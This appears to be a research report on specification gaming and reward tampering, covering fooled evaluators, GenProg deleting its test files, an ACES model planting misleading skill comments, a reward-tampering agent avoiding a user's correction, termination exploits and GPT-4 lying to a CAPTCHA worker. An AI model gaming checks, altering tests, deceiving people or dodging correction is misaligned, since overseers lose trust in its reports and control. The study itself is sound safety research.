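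Neural network detectors can misread states that nobody could list in advance. Rainbow Teaming used an evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could fix the weaknesses. A second model scored each answer by how likely it was to be unsafe. Some of the evolved prompts were so unusual that the scoring model labeled safe answers as unsafe. The search kept these prompts, so its collection filled up with attacks that didn't work. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares answers, which proved harder to fool.

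### Misleading appearances

The robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object came from a 2017 project on learning rewards from human judgments. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of the robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The algorithm inferred a reward from these choices and trained the robot on it. The clips showed only one angle, so a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it.

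The judges correctly wanted the hand to hold the object, and they would have scored it correctly if they had been able to judge depth. The team added visual cues to make this easier. Krakovna and colleagues, in their article for DeepMind, say that additional feedback can also correct an agent's exploitation of a learned reward. In this case, more feedback from judges with the same flat view would have repeated the same mistake.

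An evaluator can also produce misleading results because it tests behaviour in unusual conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. He wanted to isolate how they adapt to high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

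Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

His first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms replicate faster when they perform certain tasks, and they then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs such a task with probability $p$ passes a single test with probability $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$, half of these mutants pass, and the survivors replicate faster than their ancestors.

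Repeating the test would have caught more of them, but not all. Only about 3% of mutants with $p = 0.5$ would pass five tests in a row, but 59% of those with $p = 0.1$ would. Ofria's final fix dropped the separate test, which left no difference between test and normal conditions to exploit. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

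Text can also mislead an evaluator. In 2024 Pourcel and colleagues built ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution, targeting a particular combination of skills drawn from ten programming skills. The system checks that the code works, and then another language model reads it and labels the skills the puzzle actually requires. The label determines where the puzzle goes in an archive, which the system tries to fill with as many different combinations as possible.

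In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the archive with only three puzzles. The generating model began to put a long comment at the top of its code listing advanced skills that the puzzle supposedly needed, even when the code was a simple script unrelated to them. The labelling model copied the skills from the comment, so most of the archive filled up and the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of difficult problems. The team fixed this by giving the labelling model only the Python solution, without the description.

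The repair for the robot hand was to give the judges more information, whereas the repair for ACES was to give the labelling model less, because some of its input came from the system it was judging. Applying the robot hand's repair to ACES could make the problem worse.

### Altered evaluators

The clearest older case of an altered evaluator is a GenProg candidate that deleted its test's target files, which gave every candidate a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues report that the perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations, although the programs were still obviously broken.

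The candidate gained no advantage over its rivals, and once every candidate has the top score, the search has no basis for choosing between them. A sudden jump in the whole population's scores is therefore a good warning sign that something has happened to the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues don't report a specific repair for this exploit. Either treating a missing file as a failed test or making the files read-only would have stopped it.

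In 2019 Krakovna said there was still no real example of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, the route by which the reward reaches the agent. She thought this was probably because agents of the time had too few actions available, and she considered such control very different from exploiting a bug. The GenProg case, already published by then, probably doesn't contradict her. The candidate destroyed some of the evaluator's data but could not choose its own score, which was perfect only because of how the test was written.

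Her reason is much weaker now that coding agents can edit files and run programs, and can sometimes access the tests that score their work. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies altered tests, logs and tools as a separate level. Her remark is best read as describing the agents of 2019. However, many newer exploits still leave the evaluator unchanged. The hallucinating NetHack agent and the misleading comments in ACES, both from 2024, did not alter the program or model that did the judging.

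### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put all these failures into one mathematical model. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, which measures what the designer wants. A corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the observed reward $\hat{R}(s)$ that the agent receives:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

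The function $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged in states where the evaluator works properly. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and in that state $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1, the maximum.

The model treats the CoastRunners boat the same way, with the lagoon as a set of corrupt states, even though no sensor failed and the fault was in the choice of reward. The model therefore doesn't help much in deciding which part of a task is at fault, but it can be used to work out what an agent could do about a fault that nobody has found yet.

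Suppose the shower robot can go to any of four rooms and stay there. The table gives the reward per step in each room. The last column describes another possible world that would produce exactly the same observed rewards.

| Room | True reward | Observed reward | True reward in the other world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
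| Shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary learning algorithm sends the robot to the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 at every step and does nothing useful. It earns 0.8 less true reward per step than it would by staying in the kitchen. This shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards is called regret.

The robot cannot tell from its observations which world it is in, so distrusting the shower could also be a mistake. In the other world, the shower reading is correct, and the sensors in the kitchen and the hall are wrong. A robot that chooses the kitchen over the shower there gets 0.2 when it could have had 1, and again loses 0.8 per step.

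Each room's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the robot's do too at every step, whatever it does. The best available rewards are 0.8 in one world and 1 in the other, which add up to 1.8. The robot's regrets therefore add up to 0.8, and at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. Splitting its time equally between the kitchen and the shower gives a regret of 0.4 in both worlds, so no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

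Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Their proof pairs each world with a mirror image, as in the table, by replacing every true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and adjusting the corruption so the observations stay the same.

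The theorem allows any corruption, which is a more pessimistic assumption than most real situations call for. Everitt and colleagues therefore also assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt. In the example, $q = 1$ rules out the other world in the table, because two of its sensors are wrong. But it is still possible that every sensor works and the shower really is worth 1.

They show that with two or more corrupt states, an agent can still do badly under this assumption, even in an easy environment where it can reach every state, stay in any of them and find many good ones. In the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

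More surprisingly, the result is the same for an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The agent still prefers whichever observed value best indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state can produce exactly that value.

### Checking one state from another

The robot learns about the shower only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is broken. To address this, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. They write $\hat{R}_s(s')$ for the reward that the agent observes for state $s'$ while in state $s$.

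Now suppose the robot can ask what any room is worth, whichever room it is in. In the shower, the short circuit makes every answer 1. The answers in the other three rooms are correct, so the robot gets the answer 0 for the shower when it asks from the kitchen, the bedroom or the hall, and 1 when it asks from the shower. If it knows that at most one room is corrupt, it can trust the majority answer.

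The general condition is that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state that the designer knows to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. At most $q$ of those observations can be wrong, so the correct ones outnumber them. With four rooms, the condition holds for $q = 1$ but fails for $q = 2$, because two wrong observations could tie with two correct ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition holds only if the designer knows that every state is safe or if nothing is corrupt.

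Everitt and colleagues compare some ways of getting such feedback. A person could carefully evaluate recorded situations while the robot is back in the laboratory, where its sensors are known to work. A system could also learn values from stories, which can describe any situation and are available to it almost anywhere. They think both methods could overcome sensor faults under fairly realistic assumptions. They are less confident about learning from the actions of a person nearby, because those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states and the agent may have to observe them through the same broken sensor.

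All this assumes that the fault comes from where the agent is, not from what it asks about. If people everywhere wrongly believe that the shower is the best place for a robot, all four answers will be wrong. In the robot hand case, ten judges watching the same video would all have made the same mistake, while one judge with a second camera could have seen the gap between the hand and the object.

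### Choosing at random among high scores

Where richer feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent optimise its reward less strongly. A quantilising agent first explores, then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. With a threshold of 0.8, the shower robot picks the kitchen or the shower and averages a true reward of 0.4.

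The method does better when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the easy environments described above, with $|S|$ states in total and a well-chosen threshold, the long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06.

They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one. The table shows average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs, with a threshold of 0.8.

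| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilising, observed | Quantilising, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.979 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.944 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The observed rewards are similar throughout, so someone who saw only those numbers would not know that one agent was nearly useless. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent usually ended up on one of them. With a single goal tile, its true reward was far below the 0.45 expected from an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised that reward to 0.378. The right threshold therefore depends on how common good states are, which a designer may not know. The results also varied widely between runs, because an unlucky agent picks the corrupt tile and stays on it.

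Everitt and colleagues leave several harder cases open. Their model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state never changes. An agent that could build something around its own sensors would break the second assumption.

### Removing the reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for ways to design agents that can plan ahead and could tamper with their rewards, but would gain nothing by their own objective from doing so. They separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, which means changing how observations relate to task-relevant facts in ways the designer didn't intend. Deleting GenProg's target files fits the first category, and putting a hand in front of the camera fits the second. Eating the yellow mold probably also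 counts as input tampering on this definition, because it changed how the monsters appeared on the screen, although the fix would still be a better detector.

In one example of reward function tampering, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the settings wrongly reward rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

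The first remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings at step $t$. At step $k$, a standard agent chooses its plan to maximise the first of these sums, and the modified agent the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $m$ is the last step. Changing the later settings can directly raise the first sum but not the second.

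This gives the agent a reason to protect its present settings if it takes into account that it will act on different ones later. In the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its settings would never change. It neither seeks out the tiles nor avoids the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. However, it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents either. A designer has to decide whether letting people change the reward function matters more than protecting it from other changes.

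Another approach is to make the user's real wishes the objective and treat everything the user says or does as evidence about them. Corrupting the evidence would then only make the agent worse at its own task. However, the designer has to specify in advance how the evidence relates to the wishes, and a mistake can lead the agent to ignore a valid correction. In a variant, the agent estimates what reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and optimises that. Both designs give the agent a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it might do so by unpleasant means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

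The example of tampered inputs is a version of the grid in which the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A reward function that sees the whole history of actions and observations could withhold reward for this. In principle it could reward only one exact sequence of moves that completes the task, but anyone who knew that sequence could program it directly. The more practical proposal is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that learns to predict what it will see once the lens is clear again has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, and the pictures don't change that.

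| Proposal | Guards against | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with the present reward function and ignore later changes | Altered reward function | Nothing outside the agent reacts to the reward function; reward depends only on the state of the world |
| Treat the user's wishes as the objective | Altered reward function | The designer correctly specifies how the user's behaviour reflects those wishes |
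| Use the reward function that a harmless policy would have led to | Altered reward function | The agent can predict how the user would have given feedback |
| Reward the whole history | Tampered inputs | Some fixed policy reliably does the task, and the reward function can recognise success |
| Reward the agent's beliefs | Tampered inputs | The reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, and observations sometimes reveal real progress |

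The assumptions are easy to break. For example, if other people or programs can inspect the reward function, an agent may have a reason to change it just to convince them that it will cooperate. If a belief-based reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can score by coming to hold those beliefs. This is another case of a misread state, but here the state is inside the agent.

Everitt and colleagues argue from causal diagrams, report no experiments, and leave practical algorithms to later work. They also accept that an agent with no incentive to tamper may still pursue a badly chosen reward. They prefer to remove the incentive because they don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. For a system like GenProg, isolation is still the simpler fix. Its search doesn't plan, so there is no planning to redesign, but the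 test could compare every candidate's output with a protected copy of the target files. Deleting the originals would then not affect any candidate's score.

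## Loose rules for ending or timing an episode

Every return in the sections above sums rewards up to a final step $T$. The designer writes the rule that sets $T$, but the agent's actions often determine when the rule ends the episode. A walking robot may end its episode by falling over, and a game-playing agent by dying or winning. An agent that can lengthen or shorten its episode can raise its return by doing so, even when the reward for each step looks right.

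### Quitting and stalling

Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point for every step, which is a common way to encourage speed, and gains 10 for reaching a goal 20 steps away. An exit 3 steps away ends the episode and pays nothing. Without discounting, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{goal}} = -20 + 10 = -10 \qquad\qquad G_{\text{exit}} = -3$$

so the robot does better by quitting. The exit carries no reward of its own, but it stops the losses. The designer could make the goal worth more than 17, or charge more than 7 for leaving. Both numbers depend on the distance to the goal. If the robot started 40 steps away, with the exit still 3 steps away, the goal would have to be worth more than 37. A bonus of 20 would therefore produce a robot that finishes from nearby starts and quits from distant ones.

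*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a controller to keep a wearable walking robot upright after a push. The simulated episode ends when, for example, the pelvis leaves its permitted range or the feet collide. The paper warns that unless the reward is always positive, the agent "tends to kill itself on purpose".

Always-positive rewards have the opposite problem. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Surviving for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. If the robot instead survives for 10 steps and then finishes for a bonus of 50, it gets

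$$\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{10}\times 50 \approx 9.6 + 45.2 = 54.8$$

so it does better by never finishing. At the moment of finishing, the robot swaps an endless stream of rewards worth 100 for the bonus. The bonus must therefore exceed 100, however near the goal is.

A time limit changes these numbers without touching the reward.

| Time limit | Finish after 10 steps | Never finish | Finish on the last step |
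|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 54.8 | 39.5 | 69.4 |
| 150 steps | 54.8 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| None | 54.8 | 100 | No last step |

Finishing early scores higher than never finishing when the limit is 50 steps, but not when it is 150. Under either limit, the robot scores highest by waiting until the last moment to collect the bonus. A bonus above 100 also removes the incentive to wait, because delaying it by one step then reduces its value by more than the 1 point that the step earns.

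Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of a $T$-step episode. If every episode has the same length, this amount is the same for all policies, so it doesn't affect which is best. If the agent can influence $T$, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

The sign of the reward can also come from a formula chosen without regard to episode length. In adversarial imitation learning, a network estimates the probability $D$ that the agent's action in a given state came from an expert's demonstration. Researchers commonly turn this into a reward of either $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, or $\log D$, which is never positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that the first can lead an agent to loop and collect reward instead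 of completing its task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) observes that the first has worked well in tasks that need a survival bonus, while the second is often used in tasks with a penalty for each step. An imitation method may look successful partly because its formula happens to suit the task.

### Short scoring windows

An agent can also exploit the timing of the scoring. Sims's land creatures did this by toppling over during their ten-second trials. Lehman and colleagues add that some somersaulted to gain more horizontal speed.

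A rough calculation shows why the length of the trial matters. If a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples around its foot, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres a second over a ten-second trial. A creature that crawls at 0.2 metres a second covers only 2 metres in that time. After a minute, the pole has still moved only 5 metres, but the crawler has covered 12.

A longer trial would therefore have helped, but taller bodies could have evolved in response. Sims's settling period, which let each creature fall before scoring began, removes the advantage of height altogether if it lasts longer than the fall. Taller bodies take longer to fall, so the designer should either combine a fixed settling period with a limit on size or wait until the body stops moving.

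Ignoring the start of a trial can also create a loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe a search by Cully and colleagues for ways a six-legged robot could walk with damaged legs. The search looked for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including the one where no foot ever did. The team thought that combination was impossible, but a simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It met the requirement because the simulation didn't score the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over. Lehman and colleagues count this working gait as a legitimate surprise, but it wouldn't satisfy a designer who needed the feet to stay off the ground from the start.

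A short window also played a part in an experiment with real electronics. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how Layzell evolved circuits from ten transistors, aiming for a steady oscillation at 25 kHz without capacitors. After a delay of 5 milliseconds to let the measuring equipment settle, a computer took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the fitness was

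$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the signal, $f$ is its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies in the 20 readings, and $k$ is a constant. The formula rewards a strong signal, a frequency near the target, and a frequency that stays constant.

Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The radio signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

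A longer window would have made the test of constancy stricter. Extra readings can lower $f_{\min}$ or raise $f_{\max}$, but never the reverse, so the ratio can only fall or stay the same. However, the formula also rewarded signal strength, even when the signal was noise. Layzell had included this reward on purpose to give evolution a starting point, because circuits that oscillate at all are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The reward for noise led evolution towards amplifiers, and the window then let the radios pass as oscillators. Bird and Layzell blame the reward, which a longer window would have left in place.

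### Cutoffs for falling

Designers of walking robots usually end an episode when the robot falls. According to Dharna and colleagues, this saves computing time and keeps a good walk from getting a bad score because of what follows. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for wasted energy reduce the return that the algorithm credits to the earlier steps.

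But ending an episode when the agent falls also makes staying upright valuable in itself. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) tried to train a simulated humanoid to follow a path around obstacles. When falling ended the episode, the humanoid moved close to the side walls for balance and stayed on its feet for the whole trial, but it neglected the path. As with stalling, it could keep collecting reward by prolonging the episode, and staying near the wall was the safest way to do that.

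Batra and colleagues instead removed the cutoff because, they told Dharna and colleagues, they wanted to see what their algorithm would find without it. Like Cully's, their search looked for gaits that differed in how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they assumed that neither foot could stay off the ground the whole time. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely touching the ground with either foot.

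This is weaker evidence of specification gaming than it first appears. The team had removed the rule out of curiosity, and the search was meant to collect unusual gaits, so it is hard to say that the result defeated their purpose. It also doesn't show that an agent trained only for speed would slide on its hips. But it does show how much the benchmark relied on the cutoff to produce a robot that walks forward fast, since the reward covers speed and the cutoff enforces much of what people mean by walking.

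Other robotics papers also report that the rule matters, though they don't isolate its effect. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) says that starting and ending conditions strongly affect what a robot learns. It ends an episode if the robot collides with itself or if its root, the reference point of its body, comes within 60 cm of the lowest foot contact. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried two cutoffs for a humanoid, one based on the distance from head to feet and the other on the distance from head to ground. It reports that results tend to be sensitive to the termination condition, but also to the reward, the algorithm, the exploration strategy and the random initial weights. Results varied a lot even between runs with identical settings, so a single strange gait is weak evidence for which of these caused it.

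A height cutoff is also wrong for some tasks. A robot learning to crawl would fail it immediately. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) therefore compares the robot with the motion it is supposed to copy. The episode ends if the robot's position, orientation or joint angles are too far from the target when the robot should have reached it, so lying down counts as a failure only when the robot should be doing something else.

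### Dying and pausing

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player collects birdseed and flees a coyote. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a known exploit in which agents die on purpose near the end of the first level. Dying at the right moment sends them back to repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than they would on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

The points themselves are reasonable, but the rule for what happens after a death is weak because it lets the agent collect the same kind of reward again in familiar surroundings. If the missing life count explains the Q\*bert agent's cliff trick, that exploit also depended on too small a penalty for dying.

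*Trial without Error* calls the Road Runner exploit a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. A skilled player scores more by going on, so the exploit gives the highest score only to an agent that is still bad at the second level. Ending the episode at the first death would prevent the replay, but it would also remove later chances to practise the second level. A designer could instead keep the lives and stop rewarding the agent for parts of the level it has already completed.

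A program that plays old Nintendo games kept a game of Tetris from ending by pausing it and leaving it paused. From a short recording of a person playing, the program picks out numbers in the game's memory that tend to go up. It then searches for button presses that raise those numbers, checking each choice by simulating possible futures up to 800 frames long. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, didn't complete any lines, and pressed pause just before the next piece would have ended the game.

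Tetris ends when the stack gets too high, but no piece falls during a pause, and the set-up neither penalized paused time nor ended the trial because of it. The scoring may also have favored pausing, since some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, probably keep rising while a game is paused. The program that paused Tetris also paused another game, Bubble Bobble, for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. Banning the pause button would have prevented both pauses. Limiting how long a pause can last would have allowed short pauses and still ended the Tetris game.

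### Repairing the end of an episode

Time limits cause trouble when the learning algorithm confuses them with real endings. Many algorithms estimate what a state is worth by adding the next reward to their own estimate for the state that follows, a method called bootstrapping. If $V(s')$ is the estimate for the next state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate for the present state towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

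or towards $r$ alone if the episode is over. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the right choice depends on why the episode stopped. If the robot fell off a cliff, nothing follows and $r$ alone is correct. If the designer just stopped the simulation after 50 steps to give the agent more varied experience, the robot could have carried on, and the algorithm should still add $\gamma V(s')$.

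The mistake can be large. If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and always stays in the same state, that state is worth 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. With a limit of 50 steps, one update in every 50 wrongly counts future reward as zero. The estimate then settles at about 34, the solution to $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.98\,V$.

When the deadline is part of the task, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving the agent the remaining time as an observation. Otherwise the same observation can come 40 steps before the end or 1 step before it, and the agent cannot tell which.

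Neither repair corrects a bad reward. In the stalling example, a robot that valued survival at 34 would take the bonus of 50 straight away, as its designer wanted, but only because it undervalued survival. With the time limit handled correctly, it would value survival at 100 and stall, which would expose a fault in the reward that the first mistake had hidden.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* deals with real endings. It adds an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Most methods implicitly give this state a reward of zero. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that the method instead adds the discounted rewards of this state to the reward for the final step, $r_T$. If the absorbing state pays a constant $\rho$ (rho) at every step, the total is

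$$r_T + \gamma\rho + \gamma^2\rho + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

The usual reward of zero in the absorbing state made quitting attractive in the maze because the agent otherwise lost 1 at every step. If the designer sets $\rho$ to −1 instead and $\gamma$ is 0.99, quitting is worth −100, the same as wandering forever, while reaching the goal is worth about −92. In the stalling example, a reward of +1 in the absorbing state makes finishing worth about 144, compared with 100 for surviving forever.

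Fixed values like these don't suit every task. If a walking robot went on earning 1 per step after a fall, it would lose nothing by falling. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* therefore learns the value from the expert's demonstrations, which include the states where the expert's episodes end. The drawbacks are that a task with an end becomes an endless one and that adding the absorbing states takes extra code.

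For bursts like those of Sims's creatures, a designer could also start scoring at a random time. If a fall takes two seconds and scoring starts at a random moment in the first 50 seconds, only 4% of trials would include any of the fall. With just one trial per creature, evolution could still favour the few whose scored period happened to include the fall, so the designer should average several trials. This suggestion rests on arithmetic, and Sims managed without it.

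### Whether termination is a separate kind of fault

Absorbing states are also a good argument against giving termination its own category. Ending an episode is mathematically a move into a state that gives no reward and cannot be left, and the rules for moving between states belong to the environment. A scoring window, as noted in the comparison of taxonomies, is equivalent to a reward of zero outside it. The environment and reward categories therefore seem to cover both endings and timing. Existing collections do without a separate category. Lehman and colleagues file Sims's creatures under faulty fitness functions, and Dharna and colleagues file the hip-sliding humanoid under weak environments.

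However, rewriting the window as a reward gives the agent a reward that it can't predict from its observations, unless the designer changes the observations too. A reward that switches on after two seconds depends on the clock, which a standard agent can't observe.

There is also direct evidence that the ending rule matters on its own. Batra and colleagues got hip-sliding by removing one cutoff. In the table of time limits, the reward and the maze stay the same, but whether it is better to finish early or never finish depends on the time limit. Robotics engineers already treat these rules as a separate tool. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* presents its termination conditions as a key contribution and argues that they help enforce hard limits on a real robot in a way that bounding quantities in simulation alone does not.

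On balance, the separate category is worth keeping, but it should be narrow. A case belongs there if changing only the ending or the timing would stop the exploit and leave the task otherwise intact. Sims's creatures pass this test because his settling period stopped the exploit without otherwise changing the task. The hip-sliding humanoid also passes, if it counts as gaming, since restoring the cutoff would stop it. The evolved radio probably fails, because a longer window would still have rewarded noise. Road Runner and Tetris are less certain, since each has a plausible repair outside the termination rule. Road Runner could be fixed by rewarding only new progress, and Tetris by removing the pause button.

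## Which mechanisms are most common in the record

Two papers and a public list contain many of the known cases of specification gaming. Counting these cases gives a first idea of which part of a task goes wrong most often, but the result depends heavily on what counts as one case and how people collected them.

### Where the collected cases come from

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask researchers in artificial evolution for anecdotes, and made everyone who contributed a selected anecdote a co-author. They call the 32 anecdotes they kept a "greatest hits" collection, and the submissions they rejected may have involved a different mix of faults.

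Dharna and colleagues present their 26 anecdotes from 2026 as a sequel. Sixteen are new accounts from the researchers involved, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. The team mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would manipulate or coerce someone, because they wanted behaviour that surprised people working on something else.

Victoria Krakovna's public list began in April 2018 with 30 examples from earlier lists. People added 20 more through an online form over the next year or two, and the list held around 60 by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a stored copy of the list, has 74 lines, at least one of which is not an example. Krakovna checks that each entry games its objective and isn't merely surprising. Since she drew partly on Lehman and colleagues, adding her total to theirs would count some cases twice.

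The collections also share curators. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped lead the 2018 paper and co-authored the 2026 paper with Krakovna. Agreement between the collections is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent collections would be.

The two papers describe their cases in enough detail to sort them, so the counts below use only those.

### Counting anecdotes and counting exploits

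Faults in the reward and faults in the environment are almost equally common, counting only anecdotes that have their own headings. Lehman and colleagues list five anecdotes under misspecified fitness functions and six under unintended debugging. Dharna and colleagues list six under flawed rewards and six under weak environments.

One heading often covers several exploits. Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve jumping creatures, for example, produced two. After some creatures evolved into tall towers, he changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some of the next creatures, which had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, scored nearly ten times as well. At the start of the trial, such a creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without any jumping.

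When counting by exploit, two behaviours are separate if they used different faults, or if one appeared after the researchers had fixed the fault behind the other. Krcah's tower and pole therefore count as two exploits, while Karl Sims's falling creatures count as one, even though some also somersaulted.

| Way of counting | 2018 paper: faulty fitness function | 2018 paper: bugs | 2026 paper: flawed reward | 2026 paper: weak environment |
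|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headed anecdotes | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Individual exploits | 13 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Exploits, without three tasks done as asked | 13 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The seven flawed rewards in the 2026 paper include the NetHack agents that killed monsters for points, which have no heading of their own.

The last row leaves out three cases in which the system did what the task asked. In one, a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm, but the arm still reached its target by whipping its elbow back and forth until the whole robot turned. In another, an arm had a gripper that could not open. It forced the gripper open around a box by hitting the box, then moved the box to many places, as its score required. This case is arguable because the experimenters had disabled the gripper on purpose.

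The third case comes from a staged safety test in which the language model GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Researchers suggested hiring a person to solve it. When the worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The lie is worrying, but GPT-4 told it to complete the task it had been given, which was to get past the puzzle.

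In the 2018 paper, bugs lead faulty fitness functions by six to five when we count headings, but faulty fitness functions lead by 13 to eight when we count exploits. Three of those 13 appeared after someone had fixed an earlier exploit: Krcah's pole, the organisms that Charles Ofria's second test failed to catch, and the second impossible arrangement of carbon atoms. Counting exploits therefore gives more weight to teams that kept patching than to teams that gave up after one. Without those three, the lead shrinks to ten against eight.

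Lehman and colleagues believe a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people. The count by exploit supports this, but only weakly. Their category is also very broad, since it includes some evaluator and termination faults.

### The same exploits under four mechanisms

To see how much the breadth of the categories matters, we can sort the exploits again by the part of the task at fault:

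- **Termination:** changing only when the episode ends, or when scoring happens, would stop the exploit and leave the task otherwise intact.
- **Environment:** the simulator, game or apparatus allowed something that the designer had assumed impossible.
- **Evaluator:** a judge, test or detector misread what happened, or the system altered it.
- **Reward:** the other parts worked, and the formula still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

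If two parts were at fault, the case goes to the one that the researchers mainly repaired. If they reported no repair to either, it goes to the part nearer the final score, in the order environment, evaluator, reward. All such cases count as doubtful.

The table applies this rule to 40 exploits. The count is original to this report, and nobody else has checked the sorting. The table adds five exploits from Dharna and colleagues' chapter on foundation models. Question marks show doubtful cases.

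| Mechanism | 2018 paper | 2026 paper | Total | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
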